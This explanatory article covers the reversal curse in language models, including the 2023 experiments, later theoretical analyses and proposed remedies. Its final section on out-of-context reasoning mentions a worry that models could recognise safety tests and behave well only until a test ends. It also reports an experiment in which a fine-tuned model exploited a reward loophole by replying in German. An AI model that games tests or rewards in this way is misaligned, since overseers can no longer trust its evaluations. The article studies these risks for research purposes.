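# The reversal curse: why language models trained on "A is B" can miss "B is A"

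## The 2023 experiments on invented people and celebrities' parents

The reversal curse is the failure of a language model trained on "A is B" to become any more likely to answer "A" when asked about B. In the best-known example, from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the effect, opens with this example. It is one of the weaker parts of the paper, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on invented people.

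### Weights and context windows

All the models in the study are autoregressive language models, which learn by predicting each next piece of text from the text before it. Given the words "Tom Cruise's mother is" in training, such a model assigns a probability to everything that might follow. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the words that did follow slightly more probable. Repeating this over a vast amount of text is called pretraining. The model keeps no copy of the sentences to consult later, so whatever it retains about Tom Cruise is in the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller set of texts, and it can add a new fact to a finished model with fairly little computation.

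A model can also get a fact from its context window, the text it processes when it answers, including the user's question, earlier messages in the conversation and any document the user has pasted in. Text in the context window doesn't change the model's weights, and a new conversation starts without it.

Researchers can measure the probability a model assigned to an answer it didn't give. The probability of any exact string of words is usually tiny, so they report its logarithm, the log-probability. One chance in a thousand is a log-probability of about −6.9, and one in a million is about −13.8. Numbers closer to zero mean more likely answers.

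Formally, suppose a model is trained on "n is d", where n is a name and d a description. The model shows the reversal curse if, when prompted with d, it gives n no higher a probability than a random name n_r, so that P(n | d) ≤ P(n_r | d).

Berglund and colleagues describe this partly as a failure of logic, since "B is A" follows from "A is B" if the statement is an identity. But they call that description a simplification, because language models learn to predict what people would write rather than what is true, and a model could have drawn the inference without showing it in its answers. Their more careful claim is about prediction. People who write "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" often also state the fact in the other order, sometimes a sentence later. One order is therefore evidence that the other will appear, and a model that had learned this pattern from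 its training text would give the reversed sentence a higher probability once it had trained on the original. Berglund and colleagues call the absence of this increase a failure of meta-learning.

### Invented people

Outsiders do not know what text GPT-4 was trained on, and a real fact may have appeared in that text many times in both orders. Using an invented person avoids this problem because the only sentences about her in the training data are the ones the experimenters added.

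For their first experiment Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They wanted each description to fit one person only. They then dealt the pairs at random into three groups of thirty:

- a name-first group, with sentences like "Daphne Barrington is the director of..."
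- a description-first group, with sentences like "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"
- a both-orders group, in which each fact appeared both ways round, in separate documents

Each fact appeared in thirty paraphrases, because earlier work by the same team had found that models generalise better from a fact when they are trained on many wordings of it. The paraphrases varied the phrasing ("known far and wide for being the acclaimed director of...") but kept the order the same. The facts given in both orders had thirty paraphrases in each, for a total of 3,600 documents, each a short sentence about one person.

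The experimenters included the both-orders group as a hint and did not test the models on it. A model that saw thirty people described in both orders might learn the pattern and apply it to the other sixty.

They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Then they tested each fact with ten prompts that the training set did not contain. Some of these were questions and others were sentences to complete, along the lines of "Known for being the director of...". An answer counted only if it matched the right one exactly. The largest model scored as follows, averaged over the prompts and over repeated fine-tuning runs:

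| Order in training | Forward question | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The answer to a forward question came second in the training text, and the answer to a reverse question came first. The gap between 50.0% and 96.7% is partly due to the scoring, since a model can reproduce a two-word name exactly more easily than a long description. The main finding is in the right-hand column, where the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than picking one of the thirty names at random, which would be right about 3.3% of the time. Presumably the model answered descriptions with names that had followed descriptions in training, and the correct name was never one of them.

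Exact-match scoring, however, can miss real learning in the reverse direction. If training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." had raised the probability of her name from one in thirty thousand to one in a hundred for a prompt that mentions the film, the model would still have answered with another name and scored zero. So for the name-first group, Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one, averaging over the ten prompts for each of the thirty people. In one run of the 175-billion-weight model, the correct name averaged −10.47 and the random name −10.28, equivalent to probabilities of roughly one in 35,000 and one in 29,000. A statistical test gave p = 0.81, meaning that if training had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in five.

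This is a much stronger result than the zeros in the table. It rules out the simple explanation that the model has half-learned the reversed fact and needs a better prompt, or a little more training, to produce it. Each comparison used only thirty people, so it could have missed a very small effect. But the experimenters ran it twelve times, three times for each size of model, and never found a significant difference. In eleven of the twelve runs, the correct name was on average slightly *less* probable than the random one. That probably means little, since all the runs used the same thirty people, but weak learning would be expected to make the correct name slightly more probable.

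Several readers of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, the post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues that announced the paper, objected that the English word "is" often does not mean "equals". Nobody who hears that an apple is red concludes that red is an apple, so it might be reasonable for a model not to reverse such sentences. Owain Evans, who managed the project, replied that if a model had learned that a sentence might be reversible, it should still give the reversed version somewhat more probability than before, and that the log-probabilities showed no such increase. His reply seems right, particularly because the descriptions in the experiment, such as the director of a named film or the composer of a named piece, are the kind that identify one person.

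### Attempts to make the failure go away

A negative result invites the suspicion that the experimenters did not try hard enough, and Berglund and colleagues concede that some untested set-up might always have worked. They went through a fair number:

- **Size.** The log-probability of the correct name stayed flat from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest.
- **Model family and training settings.** They tried twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 and twelve on Llama-7b, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta's Llama-1 family. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout.
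- **More data.** A larger dataset had 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, some 40,000 documents in all. The smallest GPT-3 then answered 99.9% of forward questions about the description-first group, and no reverse question about either group.
- **Another method of tuning.** Prompt tuning leaves the weights alone and learns a stretch of artificial input to place in front of the prompt. After prompt tuning on thirty wordings of the Daphne Barrington fact, Llama-7b found her name no easier to predict from her own description than from somebody else's.

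The paraphrases and the both-orders group belong on this list too, since both were there to help and neither did.

Some readers of the post looked for flaws in the training. Daniel Paleka passed on a suggestion that the fine-tuning had graded the model only on the second half of each sentence, so the name at the front never counted. He withdrew the point because Berglund and colleagues had trained on the whole sentence, as their appendix records. Another commenter, Max H, argued that the experiment exposed a weakness of fine-tuning more than of the models. He predicted that order would matter less, perhaps not at all, for facts that a model met in pretraining. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in the paper. They fine-tuned on synthetic sentences because pretraining a model would have cost too much. But Max H's prediction looks wrong given that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi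 Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic data at about the same time, found the same complete failure in reverse.

### Reversed instructions

To see whether the failure extended beyond names and descriptions, Berglund and colleagues ran a third experiment, on instructions. They wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". One training set contained instructions that put the question first, as in "Answer this question with this answer". The other put the answer first, as in "Answer with this when you see this question". At test time the model was given only the question and had to answer it.

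For 1,000 of the pairs, the training set also contained the question followed by its answer. The other 100 appeared only as instructions, and the test used those. The answer-first set therefore included 1,000 demonstrations of an answer-first instruction becoming a question-first exchange, compared with 30 demonstrations in the both-orders group of the experiment on invented people.

It made no difference. Three sizes of Llama-1, up to 30 billion weights, scored above 80% when the instruction had put the question first and below 7% when it had put the answer first. Even the few correct answers in the second case were probably luck. A model repeating trained answers at random would get fewer right, but the answers relate in meaning to the questions, so a model that picks a fitting answer it saw in training will sometimes be correct. Longer training did not help either. Over twenty passes through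 the data, the answer-first score kept varying between 0% and 7%.

### Celebrities and their parents

The paper's second experiment, the source of the Tom Cruise example, involved no training. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their mothers and fathers were. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of those parents. It succeeded for 33% of the pairs, or about 520.

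The 79% and the 33%, which people often quote side by side, are percentages of different sets. The 79% is a share of all the questions about celebrities' parents, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction. The forward score on those pairs is therefore 100%, which, taken at face value, makes the asymmetry larger than the difference between the two figures. But this selection also biases the comparison, because the pairs qualified only by being easy in the forward direction.

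The scoring also differed. A parent may have several children, so a model could correctly name Tom Cruise's sister instead of him. The experimenters therefore asked GPT-4 each reverse question ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once. Elsewhere in the paper, and in the post, they give GPT-4's reverse score as 28%. They do not explain the difference, though an average over the ten tries would be lower than a count of any success in ten. They add that performance seemed to depend on the prompt and that slightly different wording might have improved it. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know, and included an example of it doing so, which may have made GPT-4 more likely to give up.

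Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI can check what GPT-4 trained on. They suspect that the training text contains many sentences that start with the celebrity and few that start with the parent, in which case the reversal curse would produce this result. OpenAI may also have fine-tuned GPT-4 to protect privacy by withholding information about individuals, and that training may have affected its answers to questions about celebrities' families. Some of the failures would then be refusals rather than failures of recall.

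That is why they added the Llama-1 models, which were base models without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and decline certain requests. All of them did much better at naming the parent than at naming the child, and so did GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. The Llama results also partly address the selection problem, because the pairs had been chosen using GPT-4, not Llama. They don't address the first problem. A parent's name may also be a poor cue for reasons unrelated to training order, such as many people sharing it.

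Tom Cruise was an awkward example. Berglund and colleagues noted in their post that GPT-4 could sometimes name him as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the prompt changed. They expected the model to fail more reliably on less famous people whose surnames differ from their parents', such as the actor Gabriel Macht. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the post, thought Cruise was a bad example because his mother goes by several names, but that most of the other examples worked. An anonymous commenter, writing as one of the authors, agreed that the Cruise example was "not well chosen".

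It is unclear whether people would do better on the same questions. One commenter predicted that people would show the same asymmetry, since they remember the fact as one about the celebrity. Caspar Oesterheld predicted the opposite, that many people who could never produce the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer might recognise it when they heard it. Neither reported an experiment. Berglund and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people find it harder to recall sequences backwards than forwards, but they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their experiment on invented people.

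### The same fact in the context window

The authors told readers who wanted to try the celebrity test to ask for the parent first, to make sure the model knew the fact, and then to ask for the child in a separate conversation that didn't mention the child's name. If both questions are in one conversation, the model can copy the child's name from the earlier exchange, which is still in its context window.

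Berglund and colleagues also tested that route with the invented people and all four sizes of GPT-3. Each prompt contained three solved examples, then the sentence about a person in one order, then the reverse question. The smallest model got one of the thirty description-first facts wrong and all the name-first facts right. The three larger models made no mistakes in either direction.

This task is easier than recall because the model only has to find the answer in the prompt and copy it. But the control rules out one explanation for the zeros, that GPT-3 could not recognize a question about the director of "A Journey Through Time" as a question about Daphne Barrington. The largest GPT-3 model reversed every fact when the sentence was in the prompt, but almost none when it had learned similar facts by training on thirty paraphrases of each. The abstract changed to reflect this. The first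 version called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction". The conference version of *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024) omits that phrase from the abstract and adds a sentence saying that models can deduce the reverse when "A is B" appears in context.

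## Why one direction of training leaves the other unlearned, and what changes that

Two other groups found the reversal curse in the summer of 2023, and neither used fine-tuning to teach the facts.

### The same failure in pretraining

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) worked with pretrained models of up to 52 billion weights. An influence function estimates how much a model's answer would change if one more text were added to its training data, without retraining the model. The researchers looked for the texts that did most to make a model complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". These texts consistently mentioned the office before the name.

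To test the pattern, the researchers wrote texts about an invented country, the Republic of Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Texts that mentioned the office before the name made the right name more probable, and their exact wording mattered little. A sentence that began with Pfaff had much less influence. Deleting everything after his name made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone and not from its link with the presidency. The pattern also held for translation. When the prompt asked the largest model to translate English into Mandarin, one training text had an influence of 0.116 with the English first and 0.030 with the Mandarin first, which was not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

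Influence functions describe small changes around a model's finished weights. Grosse and colleagues say their method would therefore miss larger changes during training, through which a model might still learn to generalise across word orders.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch, which removes that doubt. They used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving six facts and always putting the name first. In the richer versions of the data, each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled. They also trained the models to answer reverse questions for half of the people, such as who was born on a certain date in a certain city, and then tested them on the other half. The models therefore saw reversed examples for 50,000 people, compared with thirty in the experiment by Berglund and colleagues.

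Models that could recall the facts from the name with over 96% accuracy scored close to zero when asked for the name from the facts. They failed even when the question supplied all six facts and asked only for a first name. Larger models and fifty times as much data did not help. Scores rose only when the training biographies put some of the facts before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the question is then no longer a reverse one. They also found that GPT-4, given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

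### Where the updates go

A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it. In "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the name comes first, so the model can use the name to predict the film but has to predict the name without seeing the film. Training on this sentence therefore never rewards the model for predicting the name from the film.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of only four words, two names (Daphne and Uriah) and two descriptions (director and composer). Its weights are a table of scores, with a row for each word it has just read and a column for each word it might predict next. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by the sum of that row's results. All the scores start at zero, so every prediction starts with a probability of 25%.

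Now train it on two sentences, "Daphne director" and "Uriah composer". After each sentence, the standard update (with a step size of 1) raises the score of the word that followed by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model had given it, and lowers every other score in that row by the probability of its word. On the first pass the score for "director" after "Daphne" therefore goes up by 0.75, and the other three scores in the row go down by 0.25. After ten passes the table looks like this:

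| Word read | Daphne | Uriah | director | composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne | −0.89 | −0.89 | **2.67** | −0.89 |
| Uriah | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.89 | **2.67** |
| director | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| composer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given "Daphne", the model now predicts "director" with 92% probability. Given "director", it predicts "Daphne" with 25% probability, the same as before training, and "Uriah" is just as likely. More passes over the training text would push the 92% towards 100% but leave the 25% unchanged, because nothing in that text follows "director".

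Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove that for a vocabulary of any size, the forward probability approaches one while the reverse probability stays at one divided by the number of words. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for sentences that also contain a word for the relation.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gave much the same explanation of real language models in September 2023. He suggested that when a model completes "Tom Cruise's mother is", early parts of the network combine "Tom" and "Cruise" at a single position, where a neuron responds to the combination and promotes "Mary" and the words that follow it. This acts as a look-up table entry from Tom Cruise to Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The reverse entry would need a different neuron, one that responds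 to her name and promotes his. Grosse and colleagues proposed a related mechanism, in which a network's lower layers process names in the text it reads and its upper layers produce names in the text it writes. Training on a sentence that starts with Zorald Pfaff would then change how the lower layers process his name but not when the upper layers produce it.

The toy table's entries are independent, but a real model uses the same weights for many facts, so an update for one prediction can alter others. The reverse prediction could therefore become more likely as a side effect, even though nothing in the training text pushes it up. The flat log-probabilities in the 2023 experiments show that this did not happen.

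*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the result for a model whose weights are shared in this way. The model is a one-layer transformer, a simplified form of the network behind most language models. The proof assumes that the model always gives equal attention to the entity and the relation in a question, that the entities' vectors have nothing in common, and that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband". Under these assumptions, a model trained only on husbands gives every candidate for Bob's wife the same score. Real models meet none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem explains the failure but doesn't show that it is unavoidable. The paper also proves, for the same model, that a change in the training data can remove the failure.

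### Training on reversed text

If training never requires a model to predict A from B, an obvious remedy is to add training that does. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this by training on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. They compared four ways of reversing a text: by token (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model processes), by word, by word with names kept intact, and in chunks of random length. With names kept intact, a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth starts "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends "born was Cruise". The model still reads from left to right, so it in effect learns backwards English as a second language.

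They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on facts about invented celebrities like those Berglund and colleagues had used. For name-first facts, accuracy on reverse questions rose from 0% with ordinary training to 89.7% when the model also trained on reversed text that kept names intact, and to 99% when the text was reversed in random chunks, with the words inside each chunk left in order. For description-first facts, where the reverse question asks for a whole description, accuracy was 4% with ordinary training, 6% with names kept intact, and 70% with random chunks. This suggests that the unreversed pieces must be at least as long as the answer, because otherwise the model learns to produce the answer only with its words in the wrong order.

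Reversed pretraining helped far less. Golovneva and colleagues compared a model with 1.4 billion parameters, pretrained on two trillion tokens, with others trained on half as much text in both directions, using the same amount of computation. Given a celebrity's parent and ten tries, the standard model named the celebrity 3.9% of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4%. That reverse-trained model also averaged slightly lower on nine standard benchmarks, 47.6% against 49.4%, because it had trained on less distinct text.

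### Filling in blanks

Masked training supplies the missing direction without reversing the text. It hides some of the words and trains the model to restore them from the words on both sides. If "Daphne" is hidden in "Daphne director", the model must predict it from "director", and the bottom half of the toy table starts to fill. Masked diffusion models are trained this way, and they generate text by starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps.

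Jeon and colleagues point out that this explanation leaves out why masked training on "A is B", which teaches the model to fill a blank to the left of B, should help with the reverse question, where the blank is to the right. They show that in a one-layer model, B's contribution to the score of A is the product of two numbers. The first is how strongly B suggests A, which corresponds to an entry in the toy table, and the second is how much the blank attends to B. With the methods that most current models use to encode word order, position affects only the second number. Training with the blank on the left therefore strengthens an entry that the model can also use when the blank is on the right.

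They tested this by changing how position enters the model. The training data contained pairs of letters in one order only, scattered among filler symbols in sequences of ten. Reverse accuracy was 99.8% with ALiBi, which leaves the table entry alone and adds a distance penalty to the attention. It was 43.1% with the more common RoPE and 11.5% with an older method that mixes position into the entry itself, and this ranking fits the theory. An autoregressive model of similar size scored zero in reverse.

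Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three autoregressive ones, always on facts in one direction. Two of their datasets cover parents and children, and T-REx covers a wider range of relations. The scores are percentages of reverse questions answered correctly:

| Trained on | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Qwen-3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
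| Parent to child | 48.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Child to parent | 43.7 | 54.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| T-REx | 81.5 | 35.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Qwen-3.5, the most recent of the autoregressive models, got at least 99% of the forward questions right on these three datasets and almost none of the reverse ones. It is built to reason before it answers, which can partly remedy the reversal curse, but the test limited answers to 32 tokens, leaving little room for reasoning. The diffusion models did much better in reverse, though they were still far from perfect. On the two family datasets, their forward scores ranged from 62% to 88%, so they may never have learned some of the facts they missed in reverse.

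### Identity data

The Identity Bridge method of Ma and colleagues keeps ordinary left-to-right training but adds sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. The data never includes a fact in reverse.

In the one-layer model, training tends towards the table of weights with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours tables whose rows repeat each other. Take one couple, leave out the relation words, and suppose the training data fixes three scores at 1: Alice to Bob (the fact), Alice to Alice, and Bob to Bob (the identities). Only the score from Bob to Alice is free. If it is 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24. If it is 1, both rows are the same and the norm is 2, so training favours filling in the reverse score. Without the identity sentences, only the score from Alice to Bob is fixed, and the smallest table that fits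 has zeros everywhere else. The relation word then determines which name the model outputs, because "wife" and "husband" push the answer in opposite directions.

The plain version failed when Ma and colleagues tried it in a real model. They fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama-3.2 on 100 made-up couples, and with sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" it never learned to reverse the facts. It often answered that Bob's wife was Bob, because it had learned to repeat the name in the question. Using a less direct identity, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and repeating each forward fact six times raised reverse accuracy to about 50%, compared with roughly zero for forward facts alone. Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the names. It approached 100% with one-token names (numbers, in this case) and fell to 10% with three-token names. Most full names are at least that long,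 so the method is not yet useful.

### Predicting the entity instead of its name

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested whether transformers can learn the rule. They represented each entity as a single vector, with no name attached, and trained standard autoregressive transformers on thousands of facts in both directions plus a separate set in one direction only. They used no masking and no reversed copies of the test facts. When tested on the missing direction of the separate set, the models had a mean reciprocal rank of between 0.81 and 0.98. (This score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.) Training in one direction can therefore have a side effect, missing from the toy table, that is large enough for the model to answer the reversed question.

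When Wang and Sun replaced the vectors with two-token names, accuracy dropped to 0.0%. They suggest two reasons. A model may represent an entity one way when reading its name and another when producing it, and so never connect the two. Also, entities with similar names activate overlapping parts of the network, so learning about one disturbs what the model has stored about the other.

Wang and Sun's remedy is a model that predicts its own internal representation of the next entity, using the same component that encodes the entities it has read. This design, based on an approach called JEPA, could reverse many of the held-out facts. It did worse as the network got deeper and as more entities shared a first or last name. Adding a memory layer that keeps the entities separate restored much of the lost performance. But they had to build in the location of each entity's representation and the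 assumption that each distinct name refers to a distinct entity. They acknowledge that the memory layer would interfere if two names referred to the same thing, as they often do in ordinary text.

### Solving the problem or supplying the missing direction

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what masked training changes inside a model. It compares BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, with an autoregressive Gemma-3 model trained on passages with blanks, each followed by the same passage in full. In each test, the training data also included other facts in both directions. On the invented celebrities from the 2023 paper, BERT answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%. BERT's score shows that Allen-Zhu and Li were too sweeping when they rejected BERT-like models as a remedy because such models did badly even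 at forward recall.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then stopped hiding the first entity, the A in "A is B", but kept hiding other words. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% for both models on all three datasets where they could run the test. The models therefore had to practise producing A with B in view, and reading in both directions was not enough without this. The successful Identity Bridge sentences loosely fit this condition. Each ends with Alice's name, but uses the phrase "Alice's husband" in place of Bob.

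Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the models' internal states as they answered. The states for the forward and reverse questions were no closer than expected for two separate facts, and a simple linear classifier could not distinguish true reversals from other pairs of facts. They conclude that the models probably store two entries, though a more complicated, nonlinear link could exist. The measurement is also weak because the two states come from moments when the model is about to produce different names, so they might differ even if the model held the fact only once.

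However, experiments on editing facts also suggest that the two directions need separate changes, even in models that largely escape the reversal curse. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) edited individual facts in LLaDA and Dream by altering the models' weights directly. Earlier editing methods had not changed the answers to reverse questions. When Guo and colleagues made a separate change for each direction, accuracy on reverse questions about the edited facts rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. This is compatible with the theory of Jeon and colleagues, in which the model uses the same B-to-A entry whether the blank comes before or after B, but a different entry for A to B.

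Reversed text and masked training largely solve the practical problem of getting a model to answer the reversed question, at least for facts added by fine-tuning. They supply the missing direction automatically from the same sentences, so nobody needs to know in advance which facts someone will ask about in reverse. This seems a fair way to fix the problem, since ordinary training supplies the forward direction in the same way.

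Wang and Sun answer no, because the two directions are "still not stored as one integrated piece". The 2023 experiments tested whether a model would infer the reverse of a new fact, and a model trained on both directions of every fact never has to make that inference. The evidence favours their answer. The most effective remedies train the model on the prediction it lacked, and the two that come closest to real inference, Wang and Sun's own design and the Identity Bridge, work only with hand-built structure or very short names.

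## The finding's place in Owain Evans's research on out-of-context reasoning

The researchers who named the reversal curse had started with the wider question of what a language model can work out from its training data without writing down any steps. Owain Evans, who managed the project and now works at the research group Truthful AI, calls this out-of-context reasoning. His short primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), defines it as reaching a conclusion that needs non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window.

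Evans gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. The answer is Camilo José Cela, because Swift was born in 1989 and Cela won that year. Many models can write intermediate text before their final answer, which researchers call thinking or chain of thought. If a model first writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989", readers can see the connecting step. A model that answers immediately has presumably combined the two facts inside the network, but Evans admits that researchers often can't be sure it didn't just memorise the answer. They therefore look for questions whose answers are very unlikely to be in the training data.

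Out-of-context reasoning matters for safety because someone who reads only the prompt and the answer can't see which training documents the model drew on or how it combined them. Evans (2023), in the December talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, described two possibilities. If models were good at this kind of reasoning, they could build up knowledge and form plans that nobody could monitor. They might also fill in facts that developers had deliberately removed from the training data, such as how to build a weapon or how the developers planned to test the model. If models were bad at it, and larger ones no better, new knowledge would have to come through written thinking, which people or other models could check. Removing dangerous documents from the training data would also work much better. The reversal curse is evidence for the second possibility, at least for one kind of inference.

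### Training models on descriptions of chatbots

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), the project's first paper, was about situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell whether its developers are still testing it or have released it. The researchers were concerned that a model might learn how safety tests work from papers and web pages in its training data, then recognise a test and behave well only until the test was over. To do so, it would have to connect a prompt with documents that the prompt doesn't mention, and the researchers tested a very simple version of that skill.

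Evans and his coauthors invented seven chatbots with one habit each. Pangolin answered in German, Aardvark gave a country's international calling code, and Quokka replied to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of these habits, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. Then they prompted it with a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would. A prompt about Pangolin might ask about the weather, but it never mentioned German.

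Training on 300 identical copies of each description failed. The largest GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in their automatic grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. Adding worked examples from three other chatbots made no difference without the paraphrases. With both paraphrases and examples, the largest model scored from 5% to 42%, depending on how the prompt was laid out. Scores also varied widely between habits. With one of the better prompts, the model always gave Quokka's phrase and got the calling code right about 60% of the time, but never answered in German.

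A harder version split the information between documents. Some stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, others stated that Pangolin answered in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model, a Llama-1 with 13 billion weights, averaged 9% accuracy. Yet with one form of prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. Berglund and colleagues argue that the models could only have done this by out-of-context reasoning, which seems right, since nothing in the prompt hints at German.

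They also tested whether such descriptions could affect later training. They rewarded a small Llama-1 model for its replies to a request for a film review, giving up to 1 point for a positive tone and, as a loophole, 10 points for writing in German. A model that had not been trained on the descriptions of Pangolin's German learned to write positive reviews in English, and its average reward levelled off at 0.94. A model that had been trained on them learned to use the loophole, even though the descriptions included no examples of German replies. It was soon replying in German 88% of the time, and its average reward was 9.16.

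### How the reversal curse turned up

In the reversal curse paper, Berglund and colleagues credit the discovery to two members of the team, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, who made it while working on *Taken out of context*. They also designed the first version of the experiment on reversed instructions. That experiment resembles the chatbot work, because a model reads what it should do and then has to do it, so they may have first seen the failure in the chatbot work. Balesni and Evans helped review whether publishing the result could do harm.

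The finding first appeared in print in a list of limitations near the end of *Taken out of context*. Berglund and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not predict his name after the words "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". They named this the Curse of Reversal, cited a manuscript in preparation, and suggested shuffling the order of the items in paraphrases.

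In his 2023 talk, Evans used the reversal curse to explain why the chatbot experiment had needed paraphrases. He said a model doesn't really learn a fact unless the training data states it in several orders. This can't be the whole explanation, because the original descriptions and the simpler test both went from the chatbot's name to its habit, so the 300 identical copies were already in the right order. Varied wording must also help in some other way, but the paper doesn't establish how.

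Shortly after the reversal curse paper came out, a critic on the forum where the team had announced it asked why anyone should care about a failure on questions that people rarely ask. Evans replied by placing the finding within a wider project. He described the chatbot experiments, which suggested that models can combine facts from separate documents. He also cited work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues showing that models learn which sources of definitions are reliable, and the influence-function study by Grosse and colleagues showing that larger models draw on training texts related in meaning and not only in wording. Evans wrote that, given these successes, it is useful to know which inferences models can't make. He added that all three projects had encountered the reversal curse independently, and that it interested him less for its own sake than as part of the general question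 of which out-of-context inferences are possible and which happen in practice.

That is a good answer to the critic, but in 2023 the evidence for the failure was much stronger than the evidence for the successes. Reverse accuracy was close to zero in every set-up the team tried, while the chatbot scores were low and changed with the prompt. Larger models scored higher, but they are also better at the same tasks when the instructions are in the prompt. Evans said in his talk that size had little effect after a rough adjustment for this.

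### Learning a function and inverting it

The clearest success came the following year and seems at first to contradict the reversal curse. In *Connecting the Dots*, which Evans co-wrote, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 to a number or taking its remainder after division by 2. Each function had a random six-letter name. Half the training documents gave a function's output for one input, written as a few lines of Python code, and the other half gave the results of combining functions. No document stated what any function did.

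Afterwards the model could often define a named function correctly when asked what it computed, without examples in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning first. It could also invert functions, giving the input that produces a certain output, although the training data had always put the input first. Accuracy varied widely between functions. The model defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. In a second experiment it could define and invert functions with large constants, such as *x* + 883, so its success was probably not limited to functions it had often seen in pretraining.

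Suppose the function is called "rkadzu" and adds 14. Training on many inputs and outputs teaches the model to connect the name with adding 14. If it then has to find the input for which rkadzu gives 50, the name in the question leads to the rule, and subtracting 14 gives 36. The model could already subtract, so it needs no stored link from 50 to 36. It uses the link from the name to the rule in the same direction as in training.

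A question about who directed "A Journey Through Time" doesn't include the name Daphne Barrington, and the model can't derive it from the title, since any other name would fit equally well. The model needs a stored link from the film to her, which sentences that start with her name don't supply.

Treutlein and colleagues hypothesize that the reversal curse might not apply to their experiment because they used simple functions rather than arbitrary relationships between new entities, and because the model could draw on what it knew about inverting functions from pretraining. One way to test this would be to train a model on a random table of inputs and outputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should learn to produce the outputs from the inputs but be unable to do the reverse.

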